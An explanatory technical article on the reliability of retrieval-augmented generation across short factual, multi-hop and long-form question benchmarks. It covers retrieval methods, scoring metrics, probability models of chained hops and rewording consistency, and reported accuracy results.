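# Reliability of retrieval-augmented generation on short factual, multi-hop and long-form questions

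## Retrieval-augmented generation and the three kinds of question

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents for a question and gives them to a language model, which then writes the answer. Without retrieval, a model relies on what it learned in training, which developers cannot easily correct or extend, and users cannot see where a given statement came from. A RAG system adds a searchable collection of text that people can inspect, edit or replace with a newer one. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, along with a system that searched Wikipedia before answering.

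The reliability of such a system includes both accuracy, which is how often its answers are right, and consistency, which is how often it gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Researchers measure both on benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with reference answers. Most of these questions are of three kinds. Short factual questions ask for a name, a date or a place that a single passage can usually supply. Multi-hop questions need two or more lookups, or hops, and what to look up next often depends on the result of the previous hop. Long-form questions call for an explanation of several sentences.

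### From the query to the answer

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) presents the search method that Lewis and colleagues later used. One of its example questions is "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" Before any question arrives, the builders of a retrieval-augmented system cut their document collection into passages. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. When the question arrives, a component called the retriever scores the passages against it and returns the top k, where k is a small number the builders choose. One of these passages might mention the actor Sala Baker, who played the villain Sauron in the films. The system joins the passages to the question in a prompt, the text that a language model reads before it writes. The language model,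 called the generator in this role, then gives the answer "Sauron".

The details vary. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a typical recent set-up, with five chunks of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) placed together in one prompt. The system of Lewis and colleagues read each passage separately with the question and blended the results, giving more weight to passages that matched the question better. In one of its two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

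$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z),$$

where z runs over the retrieved passages. The generator in that design never reads two passages together, an awkward arrangement for a question whose facts sit in two articles.

A correct answer does not prove that the search worked. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a benchmark of Google queries. When no retrieved document contained the answer, the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time, using either facts learned in training or clues in the documents.

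### Two ways to search, and one round or several

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Its standard form is BM25, which *MultiReQA* (2020) writes, for a query Q and a document D, as

$$\sum_{i} \text{IDF}(q_i) \cdot \frac{f(q_i, D)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(q_i, D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}.$$

Here f counts how often the query word q_i occurs in the document, and IDF is large for rare words and small for common ones. The fraction grows with each repetition of a word, but by less each time. The ratio of the document's length |D| to the average length keeps long documents from scoring higher merely because they contain more words, and k₁ and b are tunable settings. For the Tolkien question, the Sala Baker passage's BM25 score includes points for "lord" and "rings", as do the scores of thousands of other passages, but none for "villain".

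Dense search compares meanings instead. A neural network called an encoder turns the question into a list of numbers, its embedding, and another encoder does the same for every passage in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues used 768 numbers per text and scored each pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training gives a question and the passage that answers it similar embeddings, so "bad guy" can match "villain". On the Natural Questions benchmark, the top 20 passages from dense search included one with the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, a benchmark whose question writers were looking at the passage and so reused its words. Both methods depend on the user's wording, so rewording a question without changing its meaning can bring back different passages.

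A bigger difficulty arises when the question lacks the words that the search needs. One multi-hop question asks when Napoleon occupied the city where the mother of the woman who brought Louis XVI style to court died. The woman is Marie Antoinette, her mother is Maria Theresa, the city is Vienna and the answer is 1805. A system that retrieves once searches with the whole question, which contains neither "Vienna" nor "Maria Theresa". A system that retrieves in several rounds can look up the woman, then her mother, then the city, and then search for Napoleon in Vienna. Each intermediate answer is a bridge entity, which is missing from the question but needed for the next hop. However, a mistake in an early round makes every later round search for the wrong thing.

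Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tested the reading half of this idea in *MuSiQue*, the benchmark that contains the Napoleon question. One of their models split a question into sub-questions, answered them in order and inserted each answer into the next sub-question. It read from a fixed set of 20 paragraphs and ran no new searches. Agents that alternate between reasoning and web search do the same with a live search at each step.

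### Six benchmarks

| Benchmark | Questions | Origin | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 95,956 | Trivia and quiz-league websites | About 2 words |
| Natural Questions | 323,045 | Google queries | A paragraph, often with a short phrase or yes/no; sometimes nothing |
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | Crowd workers reading two Wikipedia paragraphs | About 2 words |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 192,606 | Templates filled from a database | About 2 words |
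| MuSiQue | 24,814 | Existing single-hop questions, chained | A short phrase |
| ELI5 | 272,000 | A Reddit forum | About 130 words |

TriviaQA is the usual test of short factual questions. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered its questions from 14 websites and only then collected web pages and Wikipedia articles that might answer them. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). Because the quiz writers were not working from a particular passage, their wording often differs from that of the evidence. Trivia questions also often give several clues to the same answer. One describes a man who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City. The last clue alone identifies Brigham Young, so a system can miss the other two and still be right, whereas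 in a chain of dependent facts it needs every one.

*Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, uses queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google. An annotator was given each query with a Wikipedia page from the search results, and marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and within it a short answer if there was one. For a query about the colour of John Wilkes Booth's hair, the long answer is a paragraph on his looks and acting, and the short answer is "jet-black". The query "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r" has a paragraph as its long answer and no short answer. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of all queries. They also gave a short answer or a yes or no for 36% of all queries, which left 13% with only a long answer.

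*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) was an early large attempt to create multi-hop questions in natural language. Crowd workers read the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, one of which linked to the other, and wrote a question that needed both. One worker asked for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, the bridge entity, and the other paragraph connects Wood with the answer, Malfunkshun. Roughly a quarter of the time, the workers instead compared two things of the same sort, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" Such a question takes two lookups, but the retriever can search for both names directly because they are in the question.

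HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives ten paragraphs: the two "gold" passages from which the worker wrote the question and eight similar ones. In the full-wiki setting, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, so only this setting tests retrieval. Some HotpotQA questions have shortcuts that skip the intended second hop.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, relied less on question writers. Their benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, is built from Wikidata, a database of facts in the form subject, property, object. A program joins two facts when the object of one, called the bridge entity, is the subject of the other, then fills in a hand-written template. For example, "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" joins two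 father-and-son facts, and the answer is the 5th Earl, also called John Cecil. The first article must mention the bridge entity without revealing the answer. About 30% of the questions are plain comparisons. Another 40,160 require finding a bridge entity for each side, such as the directors of two films, and then comparing them.

MuSiQue has the strictest control over chaining. Trivedi and colleagues began with a pool of single-hop questions from five existing datasets, each with its answer and a supporting paragraph. Two of the questions were "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). A program could pair them because the first answer is a named entity that appears in the second question, the second answer does not appear in the first question, and the two supporting paragraphs differ.

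Next came a test of whether the second question really depends on the first. The researchers deleted the bridge entity, leaving in this case "Who succeeded …?", and gave the remainder to trained models together with the gold paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, the link was a sham and the pair went out. The researchers also dropped pairs whose first question the models could answer with no paragraph at all. In symbols, with M for the model, C for the paragraphs and ∅ for none, a chained question should satisfy

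$$M(q_i^{\,m_j};\, C) \neq a_i \ \text{ for every link } j \to i, \qquad M(q_i;\, \varnothing) \neq a_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where the superscript means that the answer to question j has been cut out of question i. The actual filter was looser than the formula, since it applied the second condition only to first questions and tolerated some overlap between the models' guesses and the right answers.

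The program linked the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of up to four hops, and crowd workers wrote each one as a single question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" This produced 16,899 two-hop, 5,910 three-hop and 2,005 four-hop questions. Because the hops are labelled, researchers can see which hop a system got wrong.

Long-form questions need a different source, because filling in a template can't produce a good explanation. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) discards questions that ask for a single fact, a yes or no, a calculation, code or creative writing, and keeps those that need several sentences of explanation or reasoning, such as "How is pure mathematics researched?" *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where users ask things such as "How do Jellyfish function without brains or nervous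 systems?" The reference is the answer with the most votes, although 63% of the questions have at least one other answer that readers also voted up.

ELI5 has no gold passages like those in HotpotQA, because the Reddit users wrote their answers from their own knowledge. Fan and colleagues added supporting text from the web afterwards, after early trials showed that Wikipedia was too narrow for the topics. In a sample of 500 questions, 65% of these support documents contained the complete answer. Some later RAG experiments on ELI5, including those in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, search only Wikipedia, so the generator probably has to supply more from its own training than it does on the other benchmarks.

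### Scoring an answer

TriviaQA includes a question about which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009. Suppose the reference answer is "Barack Obama" and a system outputs "President Barack Obama".

Exact match gives 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, so this answer gets 0. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the system's words that are in the reference, here 2/3, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that are in the system's answer, here 1. The score is 2PR/(P + R), or 0.8. Relaxed match gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the output, as it does here.

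Researchers usually score longer answers with ROUGE, a family of overlap scores often used for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. An LLM judge is another language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer and gives a verdict. The table adds three more answers, and its last column shows the verdict a competent judge should reach.

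| System's answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Relaxed match | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Barack Obama | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Right |
| Obama | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | Right |
| Either Barack Obama or Al Gore | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Wrong |
| Michelle Obama | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Wrong |

Exact match wrongly rejects the first two answers, relaxed match accepts a hedged answer, and token F1 gives half credit to an answer that names the wrong Obama. Joshi and colleagues made exact match less strict by accepting any alternative name that Wikipedia lists for the answer. The choice of metric can still change a result considerably. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, the same set of TriviaQA answers scored 56.0% by exact match, 66.1% by token F1 and 74.0% by relaxed match.

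None of the three short-answer scores suits an explanation of jellyfish, because no two people would word it the same way. Researchers therefore grade ELI5 answers with ROUGE or an LLM judge. ROUGE has serious weaknesses on ELI5, and whichever method they use, a percentage on ELI5 measures something different from an exact-match percentage on TriviaQA.

### Right, and the same each time

All these scores compare an answer with a reference. Consistency compares a system's answers with one another, and the two can come apart.

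Suppose users ask the question about the Dodecanese Campaign in five wordings and the system answers *The Guns of Navarone* every time. It is both accurate and consistent. If it answers "Sam Nujoma" to all five wordings of the Namibia question because it stopped after the first hop, it is perfectly consistent but always wrong. This consistency may even do harm, because users tend to interpret it as confidence. For the jellyfish question, the system might give one explanation based on the ring of nerve cells around the animal's bell and another based on its simple built-in reactions to light and touch. A grader could accept both explanations even though they contain different information.

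Whether the third case is a fault depends on the use. It does no harm to a curious reader, but bank customers have reason to complain if those who ask how to "close" a savings account get different steps from those who ask how to "shut down" the account.

If a question has one correct short answer, a system that answers every rewording correctly must also be consistent, apart from differences in phrasing. This is not guaranteed for open-ended questions, so a low consistency score on ELI5 does not by itself show that any of the answers were wrong.

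### Labels that change between studies

A benchmark can be both multi-hop and short-form, because "multi-hop" describes the reasoning needed to reach an answer, while "short-form" and "long-form" describe the answer's length. HotpotQA is designed for multi-hop reasoning, but its answers average 2.2 words by Fan and colleagues' count, close to TriviaQA's 2.0. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* accordingly classifies it as short-form, along with TriviaQA, and reserves the multi-hop label for 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. An average over "short-form" benchmarks that includes HotpotQA therefore mixes multi-hop questions with single lookups.

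Papers classify Natural Questions even less consistently, because its annotators recorded both short and long answers. Lewis and colleagues and Karpukhin and colleagues used the short answers, and the latter's version keeps 79,168 of the original 307,373 training questions. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) analyses its Wikipedia passages as long-form answers, alongside answers from ELI5. The 2025 consistency study also counts it as long-form, whereas *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of benchmarks, lists ELI5 as the only long-form dataset for questions put to an open collection of documents. Trivedi and colleagues used Natural Questions as one source of the single-hop questions they combined to make MuSiQue. A "long-form" result on Natural Questions may therefore rest partly on questions that can be answered in two words, like the one about Booth's hair, and it is weak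 evidence of how a system handles questions like the one about jellyfish.

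## What probability predicts for chained and open-ended questions

The MuSiQue question about Napoleon takes four lookups. A system that gets each lookup right 80% of the time should answer the question correctly 41% of the time, because it needs all four. This is the usual explanation for why multi-hop answers are fragile, and it is partly right.

### The chain argument

Let p_i be the probability that hop i succeeds, given that every earlier hop succeeded. A chain of k hops then succeeds with probability

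$$P = p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_k .$$

If each hop succeeds independently with probability 0.8, the probability that every hop succeeds is 0.64 for two hops, 0.51 for three and 0.41 for four. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) multiplies per-step accuracy in the same way to argue that small errors per step can make a long chain fail. In a RAG system, each hop also has two steps, since the retriever has to find the passage and the generator has to read it correctly. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the hop succeeds with probability 0.81.

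The condition about earlier hops is needed because the searches are linked. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) writes the documents found at hop t as

$$D^{(t)} = \text{Retrieve}(\mathcal{K}, q^{(t)}),$$

where 𝒦 is the collection and the query q^(t) may depend on what earlier hops produced.

The probability that all k hops succeed is, by the chain rule, the product of each hop's probability of success given that the earlier hops succeeded. Researchers often know only a system's average success rate on single questions, not its rate at hop 2 after getting hop 1 right. Multiplying averages is too pessimistic when the hard hops cluster in the same questions. Suppose that half of all topics are easy, with every lookup succeeding, and half are hard, with 60% succeeding. The average is still 80%, but if each question stays within one topic, two-hop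 questions succeed 68% of the time and four-hop questions 56%, well above the 64% and 41% that multiplying the average gives.

Benchmark errors compound too, so Trivedi and colleagues removed likely annotation errors from their single-hop questions before chaining them. If 3% of single-hop questions had a wrong reference answer, 11% of four-hop questions would contain at least one question with a wrong answer.

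### Right answers without the whole chain

A system can also be right without completing the chain. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The author is Kurt Vonnegut, but a model can skip the hop that identifies him because the supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel. Trivedi and colleagues use r for the chance of answering a hop without the earlier answers. Unlike the product of the per-hop probabilities, r does not shrink as the chain grows. If r is 0.5 and each hop succeeds with probability 0.8, the shortcut is less likely to succeed than completing a two-hop chain (0.64) but more likely than completing a four-hop chain (0.41). MuSiQue's filters are meant to push r below the product.

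Guessing matters most for yes/no questions, such as whether Stanley Kubrick and Elio Petri came from different countries. A system that finds both facts 64% of the time and guesses at random otherwise will be right 82% of the time, slightly more often than on a single lookup.

The generator can also supply a missing fact from memory. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) analyses failures on scientific multi-hop questions that each model could not answer from memory. When the search never found the document for one hop, most models could not infer the answer. The chain argument should therefore hold best for material the model knows least about, such as a company's private documents.

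A system that searches in rounds can detect a failed hop and retry it. If retries fix half the failures, the success rate per hop rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the success rate over four hops rises from 0.41 to 0.66. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), an agent retrieved more of the evidence with the same retriever when it kept track of what it still had to find. Turning that evidence into correct answers required more reliable checking afterwards.

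### Why later hops are harder to find

Samadi and Rafiei (2023), in *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions*, classify questions by retrieval path, meaning the order in which a retriever can reach the documents. A question about the birth year of Sidney Poitier's co-star in *Little Nikita* follows a bridge path: the article on the film names the bridge entity, River Phoenix, and his own article gives 1970. The Kubrick and Petri question follows a comparison path. For a question q with documents c₁ and c₂, the chance of finding both is

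$$P_{\text{bridge}} = P(c_1 \mid q)\,P(c_2 \mid q, c_1), \qquad P_{\text{comparison}} = P(c_1 \mid q)\,P(c_2 \mid q).$$

Both probabilities are products of two terms, so the number of hops does not distinguish the two questions. In the question about Kubrick and Petri, missing Kubrick's article does not make Petri's harder to find. In the other, a system that misses the film's article, or searches only once, has to find Phoenix's article from a question about Poitier.

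Many questions fall in between. On a mixed path, the question and both documents share uncommon terms, so the retriever can start with either document. Samadi and Rafiei counted a term as uncommon if fewer than about one document in a thousand contained it. By this rough test, 63% of HotpotQA's training questions were mixed, about 20% were bridge and about 14% were comparison. Most second documents in HotpotQA therefore share at least one uncommon term with the question, which makes the benchmark a mild test of the chain argument. Some of its questions need only one document. For example, one question is about Eenasul Fateh, a magician and former consultant with the stage name Aladin. His article is enough to answer it, although the benchmark also lists an article on management consulting.

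Samadi and Rafiei then tried to predict a question's difficulty from how many documents mention the names in it. Given two bridge questions, their method picked the harder one 59% of the time, compared with 54% for the best older method and 50% for chance. For a question about the musicians Hayden and Buck-Tick, the method estimated the chance of finding both articles at about 1.8 in 100,000, but a retriever ranked both near the top. The estimate used only the names, while the retriever could also use "singer-songwriter" and "Canada".

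### What an embedding retriever cannot return

A better encoder might seem able to fetch all the passages of a chain at once. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit on this. Take n documents and embeddings of d numbers each, scaled to length 1. A set of k documents is returnable with margin γ if some query scores every document in the set at least 2γ above every document outside it. If every possible set of k documents is returnable, then

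$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \quad\text{so}\quad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)} .$$

The proof is a packing argument. Each set of documents needs its own query point, and the margin keeps any two of these points at least 2γ apart. A d-dimensional space can fit only a limited number of such points, so if d is too small, some sets have no query that retrieves them.

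Two-hop questions are well within this limit. At a margin of γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, embeddings of the 21 million Wikipedia passages used by Karpukhin and colleagues would need at least 14 dimensions for a search to be able to return every pair, and at least 123 for every set of 20. Karpukhin and colleagues used 768. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) restates a result that four dimensions are enough for every pair if no margin is required.

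These are minimum requirements, and embeddings did worse in experiments. When Weller and colleagues optimized document and query vectors directly, without encoding text, they needed more than 18 dimensions to make every pair of 100 documents retrievable, although the bound is only 4. Their LIMIT test contains 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two right documents. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. BM25 scored nearly perfectly, but in a 46-document version its score fell by more than 89% when synonyms replaced the original words.

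The theorem probably doesn't explain the poor scores. The 46-document version fits into 12 dimensions, and models with far more dimensions still failed it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two later studies that attribute the scores to other causes, including failures of learning, and finds that dense retrievers also often perform far below what the geometry allows on realistic benchmarks. Multi-hop search has a similar problem. There may well be a query point close to both the *Little Nikita* article and River Phoenix's, but the encoder could compute it from the question only if it had stored who co-starred in the film. Searching one hop at a time removes that need. The theorem matters more for queries that combine arbitrary categories, such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels".

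### Knowing both facts and still failing

The chain argument also assumes that a system that gets every hop right will get the whole question right. Press and colleagues (2022) tested this on GPT-3 models without retrieval in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. When a model answered all of a question's sub-questions correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. This share is called the compositionality gap, and it was no smaller in larger models. A gap g multiplies the product of the hop accuracies by 1 − g, so with a 40% gap, two hops at 0.8 would give 0.38 instead of 0.64.

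The gap has since narrowed, mostly in models that write out their reasoning. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model they tested and 39% for the largest. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, had a gap of 18%. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that written reasoning recovered 70–75% of the failures that make up the gap. They also showed that the usual measurement exaggerates the gap, because a model may answer a sub-question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. Requiring correct answers to several paraphrases of each sub-question removed 15–44% of the cases the usual test would have counted.

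A model that can recall two facts separately may still fail to combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on 100,000 invented biographies. The models got 97% of single facts right but only about 1% of questions that combined two, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding training texts that combined two facts raised accuracy on these questions to as much as 76% for people who appeared in such texts, but did not help with other people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced a similar failure inside a small model. Its lower layers identified the bridge entity, which links the two facts, but its upper layers had mostly learned to output a fact already found rather than use it to look up another.

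The strongest models now do much better even without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions this way. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, estimates that model's limit at roughly four to five hops. One test question goes from Einstein's birth city to its river, to a capital downstream, to that capital's airport and eventually to a chemical element. Astra answered it correctly in 20% of attempts. This rose to 62% when the question named Ulm instead of "the birth city of Albert Einstein", and to 100% when it started from Belgrade, the capital. Astra can presumably recall where Einstein was born, so the extra step seems to have made the others harder. Multiplying a fixed success rate for each hop doesn't account for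 this effect.

All of this concerns facts in the model's memory, whereas RAG puts them in the prompt. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught GPT-4o and three other models invented facts in separate documents. Without written reasoning, the models combined these facts no better than chance, but they succeeded when both facts were in the same prompt. Smaller models may still struggle. Yu and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model all the facts for 165 problems. It answered every sub-question correctly in only 36 of them, and still got the full problem wrong in most of those 36. For a current model that reasons in writing over the right passages, the gap should be small, so search is the likelier weak point.

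### How often two rewordings should agree

Suppose a system answers each of two rewordings correctly with probability a, independently, and two wrong answers coincide with probability c. The answers agree if both are right or if both are wrong in the same way:

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2 c .$$

With c = 0.2, agreement is 0.648 at a = 0.8 but only 0.232 at a = 0.4. Halving accuracy cuts agreement by almost two-thirds. Combined with the chain argument at 0.8 per hop, the formula gives:

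| Hops | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

On yes/no questions, two wrong answers always match, so c = 1. At an accuracy of 0.64, this raises agreement from 0.44 to 0.54 without making the system more accurate.

Real agreement should be higher than the table suggests, because the two attempts are not independent. Some questions are easy in any wording and others hard in any wording. If the chance of a right answer varies between questions with variance V, the formula becomes

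$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2 c + (1+c)V .$$

In the extreme case, a system gets 40% of questions right in every wording and the other 60% wrong in every wording. V is then 0.24, and agreement rises from 0.232 to 0.52 at the same accuracy.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a small test, again without retrieval, in which the model Qwen3-1.7B answered 20 two-hop questions, each phrased two ways. It got 12 right in one phrasing and 14 in the other. If the results were independent, it would be expected to get 8.4 questions right in both, but it got 12. The wrong answers were often alike too, because models typically stopped at the bridge entity, for instance answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Such mistakes raise c. Even with a single wording, repeated attempts can all succeed or all fail. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 got one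 arithmetic question about facts right in all 128 attempts and a harder one wrong in all 128.

Retrieval has the opposite effect. If each rewording brings back different documents, a system may succeed with one set and fail with another, and this has more chances to happen in a chained question. Only experiments that test reworded questions on a complete RAG system can show which effect is stronger.

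### Two good explanations with little in common

The agreement formula assumes one right answer, so it does not apply to the jellyfish question. Suppose there are 12 valid points to make about how jellyfish manage without a brain, and each answer makes six of them, picked at random. On average, two answers share three points. When they do, they make nine distinct points between them, so their overlap is one-third, although neither contains an error. The chance that they make the same six points is 1 in 924.

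Random choice is an extreme assumption, since any decent answer will probably mention the nerve cells. If every answer includes the same four central points and only the other two vary, the average overlap rises to 4.5 out of 7.5, or 60%. A system's apparent consistency on ELI5 therefore depends on how much freedom the question leaves and on whether the grader looks for the same content or only for contradictions.

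Unlike in a chain, an error about the jellyfish's nerve cells need not make a separate point about its reflexes wrong. If an explanation has six points and each is right 95% of the time, independently, a grader who gives partial credit will report 95% accuracy, while one who accepts only flawless answers will report 74%, the same as for a six-hop chain.

### Predictions that data can test

- Accuracy on MuSiQue should fall from two hops to four. A drop much smaller than the product predicts would point to shortcuts, memory, recovery or hard hops that cluster in the same questions.
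- With a single round of search, bridge questions should do worse than comparison questions. Searching in several rounds should help bridge questions more.
- If search is the main weakness, giving the generator all the gold passages should close most of the gap between multi-hop and single-hop accuracy. If the gap stays wide, the generator is failing to combine what it reads.
- Agreement between rewordings should be lower on multi-hop questions than on TriviaQA, but above the level that independence implies. Many of the repeated wrong answers should be bridge entities.
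- On ELI5, answers to rewordings may overlap less than on any multi-hop benchmark even when graders find few errors in them. If the answers also contradict one another, freedom of choice cannot be the whole explanation.

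## Accuracy scores on the three kinds of question

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare because each team picks its own model, documents and metric. Testing one system on every benchmark removes much of this difficulty. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* does this with its baseline, a plain RAG system without special training.

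### One plain system on every benchmark

The system searches Wikipedia once, with the question as the query. An embedding model called e5-base-v2 finds the five closest chunks, and a small open model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-3B, reads them and writes the answer. The model always takes the most probable next word (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should produce the same answer each time. The researchers tuned this pipeline for accuracy before they looked at consistency. Its scores on short answers, in per cent, were:

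| Benchmark | Llama, exact match | Llama, relaxed match | Qwen, exact match | Qwen, relaxed match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56 | 74 | 42 | 58 |
| HotpotQA | 37 | 42 | 20 | 37 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28 | 37 | 13 | 36 |
| MuSiQue | 8 | 12 | 4 | 9 |

Every score in the table is a whole number, which suggests that the researchers used about 100 questions from each benchmark. (A few scores for trained versions of the system are not whole numbers, so the sample size may have varied.) The study gives no error bars, but the standard error, a measure of how far a score is likely to stray by chance, is easy to estimate. For an accuracy p on n questions it is

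$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or about 5 percentage points for Llama's 56% on 100 questions. The 19-point gap between TriviaQA and HotpotQA is 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. The 9-point gap between HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA is only 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be chance. Qwen's scores fall in the same order, but Qwen presumably answered the same questions, so this is a weaker check than a new sample would be.

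Scores also depend on the metric. Qwen's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA rises from 13% by exact match to 36% by relaxed match, which almost closes the gap with HotpotQA. Qwen may often have put the right answer inside a longer sentence, or it may have hedged, which also raises relaxed-match scores. When the researchers had Llama write out its reasoning before answering, its exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 28% to 20% but its relaxed match rose from 37% to 41%, so it is unclear whether the reasoning helped.

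The chain argument gives rough estimates to compare these scores with. If Llama got each hop right as often as it does a TriviaQA question, it would get 31% of two-hop questions exactly right, and 23% of MuSiQue's questions, which have two, three or four hops. It scores close to 31% on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 8% on MuSiQue. By relaxed match, the estimates are 55% for two-hop questions and 46% for MuSiQue. Llama scores below them on all three benchmarks, and the gap is again largest on MuSiQue.

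MuSiQue's hops may be harder than trivia questions. The system's design is another likely cause, because it searches only once per question. For the Napoleon question, the five chunks from that search have to cover four separate lookups. The low score therefore reflects a poor match between the system and the questions, and a system that searches in rounds could do much better with the same generator.

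### Where the ELI5 score belongs

Accuracy scores on ELI5 and TriviaQA are not very comparable, because exact match and relaxed match, used on TriviaQA, check for the reference text, while the LLM judge used on ELI5 can accept any explanation it judges factually correct. The judge passed 74% of Llama's ELI5 answers, compared with 56% on TriviaQA by exact match and 74% by relaxed match. It passed 38% of Qwen's, which is below Qwen's TriviaQA score by either metric.

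The two ELI5 figures are hard to compare even with each other. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B as the judge in the Llama experiments and GPT-4o in the Qwen experiments, so the change of judge may explain part of the 36-point difference. The two generators had almost the same ROUGE scores, 21.9 and 22.1.

Natural Questions is a slightly better comparison, because the study treats it as a long-form benchmark and used the same judge for Llama's answers. Llama scored 61% on it, 13 points less than on ELI5. If both samples contained about 100 questions, that gap is about two standard errors. It might mean that explanations are easier to get right, or that a judge notices errors more easily when the question has a definite answer. To rank all three kinds of question, researchers would need to have the same judge score the short answers too, and even then an explanation would have to get many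 more things right than a name to count as correct.

### How far stronger systems have come

Larger models with better search score far higher on the multi-hop benchmarks. In *PAR²-RAG*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that first runs several searches on different parts of the question, then reads the results and keeps searching until a controlling model decides that the evidence is sufficient. They used 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, and an LLM judge compared the system's answers with the reference answers. The two newer benchmarks are MoreHopQA, which adds a further step, such as a calculation, to a multi-hop question, and FRAMES, which tests search, reasoning and factual accuracy together.

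| Generator | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MoreHopQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| o3 | 63.9 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 68.3 | 88.9 | 86.2 | 85.7 |

With 500 questions, the standard error is about two points, so GPT-5.2 and o3 are indistinguishable on three of the benchmarks and not clearly different on MuSiQue. The search procedure made a larger difference on FRAMES, where GPT-5.2 scored 59.0% instead of 85.7% when it used IRCoT, an older method that alternates between a step of reasoning and a search.

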